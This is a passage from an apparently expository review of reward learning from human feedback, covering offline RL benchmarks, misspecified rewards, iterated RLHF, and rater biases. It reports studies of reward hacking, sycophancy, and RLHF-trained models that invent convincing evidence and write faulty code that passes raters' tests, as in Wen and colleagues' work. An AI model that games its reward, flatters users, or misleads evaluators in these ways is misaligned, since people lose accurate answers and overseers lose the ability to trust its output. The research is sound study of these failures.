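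The policies in this study learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings and without interacting with the environment. The table below shows average scores over nine tasks with walking, hopping and running robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Yuan and colleagues tried three common offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), each with two designs of reward model, a simple network that scores one step at a time and a transformer that also uses earlier steps.

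| Algorithm and reward model | Hand-written reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| IQL, transformer | 82 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL, simple network | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| CQL, transformer | 78 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 76 | 75 | 52 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 76 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL and CQL, nearly all of the loss comes from turning the formula into labels. Synthetic labels cost 8 to 27 points, and replacing them with crowd labels costs at most 1 more. TD3BC doesn't fit this pattern. Crowd labels did far worse than synthetic ones with the simple network and better with the transformer. (The published hand-written-reward scores for the three walker tasks are identical under IQL and TD3BC, to the second decimal, so one set may be a copying error.)

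Learned rewards can also outperform hand-written ones. On nine tasks with a simulated robot hand, CQL averaged 2 with the hand-written reward and between 40 and 42 with every kind of learned reward. Synthetic labels did as well as human ones, so the raters' insight can't explain the improvement. The learned rewards must have suited CQL better.

### Where people's choices differ from the formula

In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic label and equally useful, depending on the task. In most of the games, training on human labels worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels, or somewhat better. But each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average five runs for robots and three for games, so small differences mean little.

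Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on the ant task. The researchers told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn to move. The reward formula also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage of human labels therefore came partly from the researchers' instructions, which in effect shaped the reward.

In the racing game Enduro, the formula rewards overtaking, but a policy that starts out acting at random seldom overtakes. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the formula with the same kind of learning algorithm. A different algorithm, DQN, reached comparable scores from the formula alone, so the raters' choices made up for weak exploration rather than providing a better goal.

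In Qbert, by contrast, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, where the player has to hop across a pyramid and change the colour of every cube. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game confuse raters. Yet in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on crowd labels scored 11,302 in Qbert, compared with 11,013 for the formula and 8,171 for synthetic labels. That policy learned from recordings of a fairly good player, and its raters had practised the game for ten minutes rather than the earlier raters' five. Because these conditions changed together, the source of the improvement is unclear.

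Crowd labels did better than synthetic ones in all five Atari games Yuan and colleagues tried, but only in Qbert and Breakout was the difference larger than the spread between runs. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, crowd labels led to a score of 33.5, synthetic labels to 3.0, and the formula to 79.9. One plausible reason crowd labels did better than synthetic ones is that points are rare. If neither clip contains a point, a program that adds up points rates the clips as equal, while a person can still prefer the one in which the paddle is moving towards the ball.

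Short clips create a similar problem with falls. In the standard versions of the walking tasks, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. A clip that stops just before the fall does not include that loss. A program that adds up the rewards in each clip may therefore favour a robot that is lunging forward and about to fall. Yuan and colleagues told their raters to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further than one walking normally. They describe synthetic labels as prone to shortsightedness. They also cite the earlier Preference Transformer work by Kim and colleagues, which found that human and synthetic labels often disagreed.

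Merk and colleagues measured how often a human annotator agreed with the shaped reward about drone flights. The annotator compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and produced 1,000 usable labels. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with the shaped reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent. Merk and colleagues conclude that the shaped reward misses qualities observers care about, such as smoothness and timing.

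The figure doesn't establish that on its own. A rater who agreed completely with the formula but answered 79 per cent of the comparisons at random would, on average, produce the same agreement. That much carelessness is unlikely, because the drone learned the manoeuvre from these labels. Still, repeating some pairs or using a second annotator would have helped to separate random errors from real differences in preference. The pairs also weren't a random sample. The reward models disagreed on many of them, and those were probably harder to judge than most.

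The policy trained on the annotator's choices flew the powerloop in simulation and then on a real 220-gram drone. Another policy learned a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. Christiano and colleagues had similar success with a backflipping hopper, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. Such goals have no formula to compare with, and although the powerloop does, Merk and colleagues don't report how the policy trained on human choices scored on it. They therefore measured the loss from labels and the rate of disagreement, but not how that disagreement affected the policy.

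### Energy, height and smoothness

Most of these experiments report only a total score, which can hide a neglected secondary goal. Reporting torque separately would not have helped much in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, because they left out the torque penalty and so no policy could serve as an energy-saving baseline. A proper test would keep the penalty in the hand-written reward, train one policy on that reward and another on human choices, and compare their torque at about the same speed.

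The raters' instructions did make some other goals secondary. For the hopper and the walker, raters first judged how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and considered its height only if the two clips were roughly tied. For the ant, standing upright came first and speed was the tie-breaker.

The ant still scored well on a formula that rewards speed, probably because once it could stand, it was upright in both clips of most pairs, and raters then chose by speed. A tie-breaker can thus gain influence during training if the policy can fully satisfy the first criterion. But a hopper can nearly always go a little faster, so raters may keep choosing by distance and seldom by height. The published curves give only the total reward for each task, so they wouldn't show whether the hopper did worse on height.

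For the walking, hopping and running robots, Yuan and colleagues told raters that the goal was to move as far as possible "while minimizing energy costs". But the detailed rules for choosing a clip covered only falls, abnormal movement and distance, so a rater who followed them would never have used energy to decide.

Yuan and colleagues scored the resulting policies with the benchmark's original formula, where the torque penalty is one term in the total. With IQL, the cheetah scored 0.7 to 5 points lower when trained on crowd labels than on synthetic ones in all six comparisons (three sets of recordings and two reward models). Either wasted effort that raters couldn't see or ordinary mistakes about speed would produce this pattern, and only separate torque figures could distinguish the two.

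Merk and colleagues raise the same concern in the 2026 version of the drone paper. An annotator can judge the shape and smoothness of a flight path, they note, but can't directly perceive angular velocities, thrust commands or energy consumption. They warn that the resulting policies may look impressive but be poor from a control engineer's point of view. This is a conjecture, as they didn't measure energy use, and their shaped reward has no energy term either. It penalises jitter in the thrust command, but a drone can use a lot of power even when its commands change smoothly.

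Yuan and colleagues did measure smoothness separately in three simulated driving tasks. They added up the car's linear and angular jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), so a lower number means a more comfortable ride. In each cell below, the first figure is for the policy trained on a shaped reward and the second is for the one trained on crowd labels.

| Driving task | Success rate | Speed | Jerk |
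|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left at a junction | 0.53 / 0.70 | 9.75 / 10.04 | 7.10 / 6.98 |
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 0.71 / 0.62 | 13.65 / 12.61 | 1.85 / 1.84 |
| Coping with cars that cut in | 0.85 / 0.80 | 13.84 / 13.90 | 0.95 / 0.86 |

The crowd-trained policies drove at least as smoothly as the others, and all three differences in jerk are smaller than the spread between runs. However, the comparison didn't include a baseline that had learned to drive smoothly. The shaped reward had eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for a collision and a penalty of 1 for each lane change, but none for jerk. The raters' instructions didn't mention comfort either. The result shows that learning from people's choices did no accidental harm to smoothness, but it doesn't show that such learning protects a goal someone cares about.

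Yuan and colleagues adjusted the shaped reward over several rounds to arrive at those eight terms, but the crowd-trained policy's success rate on the left turn was still 17 percentage points higher than that of the policy trained on the shaped reward. In one recorded case, the shaped-reward policy failed to slow down and hit the car in front, while the crowd-trained policy stopped and waited. The shaped-reward policy did better at cruising, by 9 points. Averaged over the three tasks, both policies had a success rate of about 0.7.

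A designer who wants to protect a secondary goal can also ask raters about it separately. Yuan and colleagues had workers compare clips of a walking robot on speed, stride, torso height, which leg it favoured and how human it looked. They then trained a policy that takes a desired strength for each attribute as an input. When they changed the settings every 200 steps, the robot's speed and torso height changed accordingly. In a small check, five people watched three clips made with different settings for human likeness. All five identified the most human-looking clip, and four identified the least. When raters judge each attribute separately, speed can't outweigh height as it can in a single overall choice. Raters must still be able to see the attribute, so the method wouldn't work for torque.

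### Ranked criteria and measured signals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HERON, a method in which a program compares clips using measured signals, which can include ones that are invisible on video. An engineer ranks the signals by importance but doesn't assign weights. The program compares two clips on the top signal. If they differ by more than a set margin, the better clip wins. Otherwise, the program moves on to the next signal. It discards pairs that tie on every signal. A reward model then learns from the labels in the usual way.

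The margin determines how much influence the lower-ranked signals have. Bukharin and colleagues set it to one standard deviation of the signal. If a signal follows a bell curve, two random clips fall within that margin 52 per cent of the time, so the top signal decides fewer than half of all pairs. In their traffic experiments, each level of the ranking decided a broadly similar share of pairs. Secondary goals therefore have far more influence than they would under a rule that considers economy only when two speeds are almost identical.

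In the traffic task, policies control the lights on a two-by-two grid. The benchmark's formula combines six signals: queue length, waiting time, delay, emergency stops, light changes and the number of vehicles that get through. Policies trained with HERON scored higher on this formula than policies trained on the formula itself. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a large change in one signal can have little effect on a weighted sum but still decide a comparison.

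They also tested how changing the ranking affects secondary goals. They always ranked the number of vehicles getting through first, and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. Policies did much better on a measure when it had priority. Learning from comparisons therefore doesn't have to cause neglect of secondary goals, as long as the labels reflect those goals often enough.

Some of HERON's advantage may depend on how much effort goes into tuning the hand-written reward. The main baseline was a weighted sum in which each weight was a fixed fraction of the one before, with the fraction chosen from ten options. An automated search over all the weights also found good policies, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many rounds of tuning as HERON. A shaped reward can therefore look weak in a comparison because its weights weren't tuned enough.

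Ranking also makes the labels insensitive to scale. When Bukharin and colleagues changed the cars' speed limit halfway through training, policies trained with HERON kept a high reward, while those trained on a weighted sum were sensitive to the change. The drawback is that once a difference exceeds the margin, the label is the same whether one clip is slightly worse than the other or disastrously worse.

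Four robot tasks are more relevant to energy use, because their reward formula penalizes power consumption, joints at their limits, and colliding feet. Bukharin and colleagues chose these tasks partly because these signals have no obvious order of importance.

| Training signal | Ant | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's formula | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
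| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON matched the formula on the ant and the pendulum, but it lost about 9 per cent of the score on the hopper and a third on the half-cheetah. The tuned weighted sum did equally badly on the half-cheetah, so learning from comparisons can't be the whole explanation. Power is only one part of each score, so the half-cheetah could have lost that third by moving more slowly, wasting power or both.

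## Experiments on incomplete rewards, learned and hand-written

When a policy loses a third of its score, the score alone isn't enough to tell which part of the reward was wrong. To find out, some researchers have started with a known true reward, hidden or distorted part of it, trained a policy on the altered version, and scored that policy on the true one. They have done this with rewards learned from comparisons and with rewards written by hand.

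### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Reacher's true reward combines a main objective with a penalty for effort:

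r = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (sum of squared torques)

The other two tasks reward closeness to the target, small movements and success (food eaten or scratches made). They also have terms for the person's comfort, such as how hard the robot presses.

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on each true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its moves with random ones. A program labelled all 52,326 pairs of the 324 recordings. Reward models trained on these labels predicted unseen labels well, but new policies trained on those models mostly failed. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the learned reward and the second is for the true reward.

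| Task | Reward-model accuracy | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reward models scored the failed policies above the successful ones (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so poor policy training can't explain these failures.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, higher joint speed correlated weakly with higher reward, so the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. Training then pushed the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, so even a small weight produced a large reward. The reward model also got the effort penalty partly wrong, penalising torque at one joint but rewarding it at the other on nearly every step. The arm also failed its main task, so this doesn't count as neglect, but it shows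 that a reward model can be 96.6 per cent accurate and still give a secondary term partly the wrong sign.

In Feeding, the error involved a feature that was relevant to the task. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so "further towards the head" predicted the labels as well as "closer to the mouth" did. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

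Increasing the number of labelled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6 to 60 per cent. In Reacher, success rose only from 4 to 10 per cent, and the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The half-cheetah was an exception. With the largest set of labels, its reward model correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward above the one trained on the learned reward (816 to 191). The policy trained on the learned reward still did badly, but because of the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward model received that speed as an input.

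### Distractors, hidden features and model size

Tien and colleagues then varied which inputs the reward model received. In Reacher, they removed all the distractors, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. This improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading correlation there involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, an input necessary for predicting the reward.

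Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model did even more harm. With all the food information available, a reward model (apparently a larger one than in the table) led to 97.3 per cent success in Feeding. Without the counts of food eaten, dropped or spilled on the patient, success fell to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but lost the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food as long as the reward took the food into account.

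That comparison is directly relevant to secondary goals such as torque, which a formula can use straight from the simulator. A reward model without such a quantity among its inputs has to fit the labels using its other inputs. In Feeding, the reward model put too much weight on the spoon's distance and on irrelevant joint movements.

Increasing the size of the reward model steadily improved performance only in Feeding with the largest set of labels. In Reacher, performance rose at first, then fell below the level reached with the smallest model. In one comparison, the larger reward model matched the true reward more closely on the recordings but less closely on the states the policy reached during training.

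The Itch Scratching task stayed unsolved even with more data, a larger model, no distractors and error-free labels. A scratch simultaneously requires contact, limited force and movement since the last contact. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a ready-made input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

These results are evidence against checking a learned reward only by how it ranks trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses such a check and does not train policies, because training takes a lot of computing. Its argument for the check depends on having a large and diverse set of trajectories. The Reacher test pairs ranged from expert to random behaviour, but none contained anything like the fast spin that the reward model scored highly.

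### Training a second policy on the same reward

A learned reward can also look better than it is because the policy that scored well was trained alongside it. To test for this, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, first used synthetic labels to train a reward model alongside a policy they call the sampler. Then they froze the final reward model and trained a new policy, the relearner, on it from scratch. They scored both policies on the true reward.

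In the half-cheetah task, which rewards forward speed minus a control cost, every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The runs differed in how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. McKinney and colleagues did ten runs at each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, or 50 per setting. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

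The cause is probably the mix of clips the labeller saw. A sampler with 8 million steps soon ran well, so most of its clips showed good running. Clips from the runs with 1 million steps covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. A relearner starts out flailing, so a reward model fitted mostly to good running may guide it poorly. The Pong agent trained only on early clips had the opposite problem, because its data lacked clips of later play.

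A second kind of failure occurred in a grid world with two rooms. The sampler mostly stayed in the rewarding room, so the reward model had little data on the other room and sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. With a single reward network, some relearners beat their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks made every relearner at least as good as its sampler, because one network's mistaken high predictions rarely coincide with high predictions from the others. This benefit was visible only in the relearners' scores, as the samplers' own scores hardly changed.

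These were small tests with synthetic labels, and in a simpler grid world, training the sampler for longer did not visibly harm relearners. A developer who only wants the sampler can discard the reward model. The failure matters when someone reuses the reward model to train a different policy or treats it as a record of what people want.

### Repeated rounds of retraining

Adding fresh comparisons during training did not fix Reacher-style failures in a trial by Tien and colleagues, although it can in theory correct a reward model. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten new recordings from the latest policy, labelled them against one another and against the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

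Retraining has worked better with language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a small language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a much larger model judged the answers in place of human raters, and they trained a new reward model on its choices. Over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality falls, shrank over the rounds, mostly in the first three. Some remained after the fourth round under every design they tried.

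Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the existing labels to correct the reward model for the shift in the policy's answers, and reaches a higher final reward than standard training without new labels.

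A loop of retraining can also make matters worse, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so a policy that exploits an error also shapes the data meant to correct it. Ordinary training ignores this influence. In a simplified version of their correction, each output y receives an extra reward proportional to

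−(r̂(y) − U(y)) × ‖∇r̂(y)‖²

where U is the true utility and the last factor measures how strongly retraining on y would change its own score. The policy therefore pays for outputs that the reward model overrates.

In a simulation, a small reward network was retrained on the latest 50 outputs. The standard policy approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger network could greatly improve the standard method. This effect of network size helps reconcile the result with the findings of Wolf and colleagues, whose best design also kept every round's data.

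The simulated correction uses the true utility, which a developer doesn't have. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tried two versions on a language model with one billion parameters. One used the model that supplied the preference labels, and the other estimated the error from how the reward model's scores had changed since its last update. Another AI model judged the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The first version beat standard training by 440 wins to 256, with 121 ties. The second won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The p-value for the second result is 0.029 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 on a two-sided one, so the evidence for the practical version is weak so far.

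### Hand-written proxies under stronger optimisation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and divided the faults into three types. A misweighted proxy gives the right goals the wrong weights. An ontological error replaces a goal with a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

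They trained policies on each proxy with networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward falls with size? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
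| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

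Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. That fits the theoretical point that underrating a goal can do far less harm than omitting it, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. A proxy marked "no" in the table can still be harmful. On Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

The sudden shifts came from changes of strategy. On a motorway with a slip road, small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition and warn that it is hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

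Of these tasks, the COVID one comes closest to neglect. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This met the health and economic goals but did not account for the political damage of restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Both comparisons, however, are with a smaller network trained on the same proxy, whereas a strict measure of neglect would use a policy trained on the full reward.

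Most of the harmful proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even when the correlation was measured on the behaviour of trained policies. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed correlated negatively. A high correlation is therefore a weak safeguard for a hand-written reward, just as high accuracy is for a learned reward model.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in rewards that other researchers had published, whereas Pan and colleagues designed the faults they studied. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the reward for a whole trip, and seven of those nine rewards gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked.

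An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 2 points, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 15 lowers the crash score to −10, below the score for parking. But a car that crashed halfway through every second trip, or once per 15 kilometres, would still score the same overall as a parked one.

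Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for each of the nine rewards. Even at the strictest reward's break-even rate, a car would crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.) In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included shaping terms, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of these 13 papers in detail, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms changed the best policy.

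### Which faults come from learning

Learned and hand-written rewards can both let a policy sacrifice what they omit, as the omitted-attribute theorem predicts. This happened with a reward model that lacked food counts and a formula that lacked political cost, and more capable training can make the harm worse. The COVID and insulin results come from hand-written rewards, while the policies in Tien and colleagues' main tasks mostly failed at the main objective. These experiments therefore do not support the idea that neglect is peculiar to human feedback.

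Accidental correlations are specific to learned rewards. A reward model can learn to reward spinning joints in Reacher even when every label in its training data is correct, though no engineer would write such a reward by hand. A learned reward also depends on its training clips and may be reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips, whereas a formula gives a beginner and an expert the same reward for the same action.

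Hand-written rewards have a milder version of the relearning problem. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their policy behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm and one length of training but work badly with others. Faults in hand-written rewards are easier to find than faults in learned ones, though. Knox and colleagues could use arithmetic to expose a preference for crashing, while Tien and colleagues had to train policies and trace how each input affected the learned score.

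Human comparisons would probably correct a reward that ranks crashing above parking, since nobody prefers the crash. They would be less useful for determining how many completed trips justify one crash, because a unanimous choice doesn't show how much worse the rejected option is.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) combines the two kinds of reward by keeping the engineer's formula and learning only a correction to add to it. Each comparison pairs behaviour from a policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy. Training keeps the correction near zero when the formula already ranks the pair correctly, and otherwise mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour. On the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed substantially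 fewer comparisons. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether human raters would notice a missing goal that they can't see.

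## What human raters' choices record and what they miss

In most of the controlled experiments, the labels came from a program that knew the true reward. With human raters, a secondary goal can be missing from the data before anyone fits a reward model, because the raters' choices don't reflect it. In language models, factual accuracy is especially at risk, since a reader can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent but has to check whether it is true.

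### Factual errors and confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how strongly different errors affect raters' overall scores. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error, such as a false statement, a refusal of a reasonable request, or an inconsistency (a misstatement of something in the request).

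Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each error costs:

overall score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if the error is present and 0 if not, and each w is the penalty for that error. They used the Lasso, a type of regression that pulls weights towards zero and drops those that contribute little. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusals had the largest penalty, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. The four dropped errors were also the rarest, so raters may still care about them.

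The Lasso shrinks the estimated effects of rare errors most, and refusals were rarer than factual errors (about 2 per cent of texts compared with 6), so the method doesn't explain the difference between them. Unreliable labels may explain some of it, because raters agreed least about factual errors, and noisy labels make an error's effect look smaller than it is.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer confidently or cautiously. Crowd workers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

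| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, which contained the most, even though they had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their figures are rough. But the gap between their figures and the workers' is large for normal answers and larger for confident ones.

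Raters overlook most factual errors and deduct few points for the ones they notice, so their scores only weakly reflect accuracy. Confident answers also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more confident.

Raters may overlook inconsistencies because they rarely go back to the prompt. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues used mouse tracking to record how raters read a prompt and two answers. Raters re-read an answer in about half of the trials, usually the one they later chose, but they rarely returned to the prompt.

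### Length and agreement with the user

Raters can see an answer's length without any checking. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations take more words and that some users ask for them, so choosing the longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

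Length becomes a problem when a reward model learns to reward it for its own sake. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. Either length accounted for most of the real improvement or their evaluation also favoured long answers. They attribute the problem mainly to reward models, which easily pick up length patterns in the data, as the Reacher arm's reward model picked up joint speed.

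Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user, which can teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used the features to predict which answer people chose.

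Their model predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that persuasively agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the agreeing answer 45 per cent of the time. The test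 was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model ranked highest out of 4,096 attempts.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, considered whether the user's claim was valid. They applied an AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92 per cent of test items, to three sets of human choices. These were HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues drew on; Chatbot Arena, where people write prompts and vote on two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

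| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and just over 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer still led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias towards agreement in human feedback therefore varies with who the raters are, what they are asked and which conversations they see.

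### Convincing wrong answers

If raters miss errors, training on their choices could make a model better at hiding errors instead of avoiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

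The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to human judgments of similar arguments. The programming reward was a fixed rule instead of a learned model. It checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. In the table, arrows show the change from before to after RLHF. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

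| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The raters spent at least as much time as before, so the higher approval wasn't due to laziness. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

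In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for the experiments. They report that it cut the question-answering passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. With little chance of learning to answer correctly, the policy could still learn to be persuasive. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

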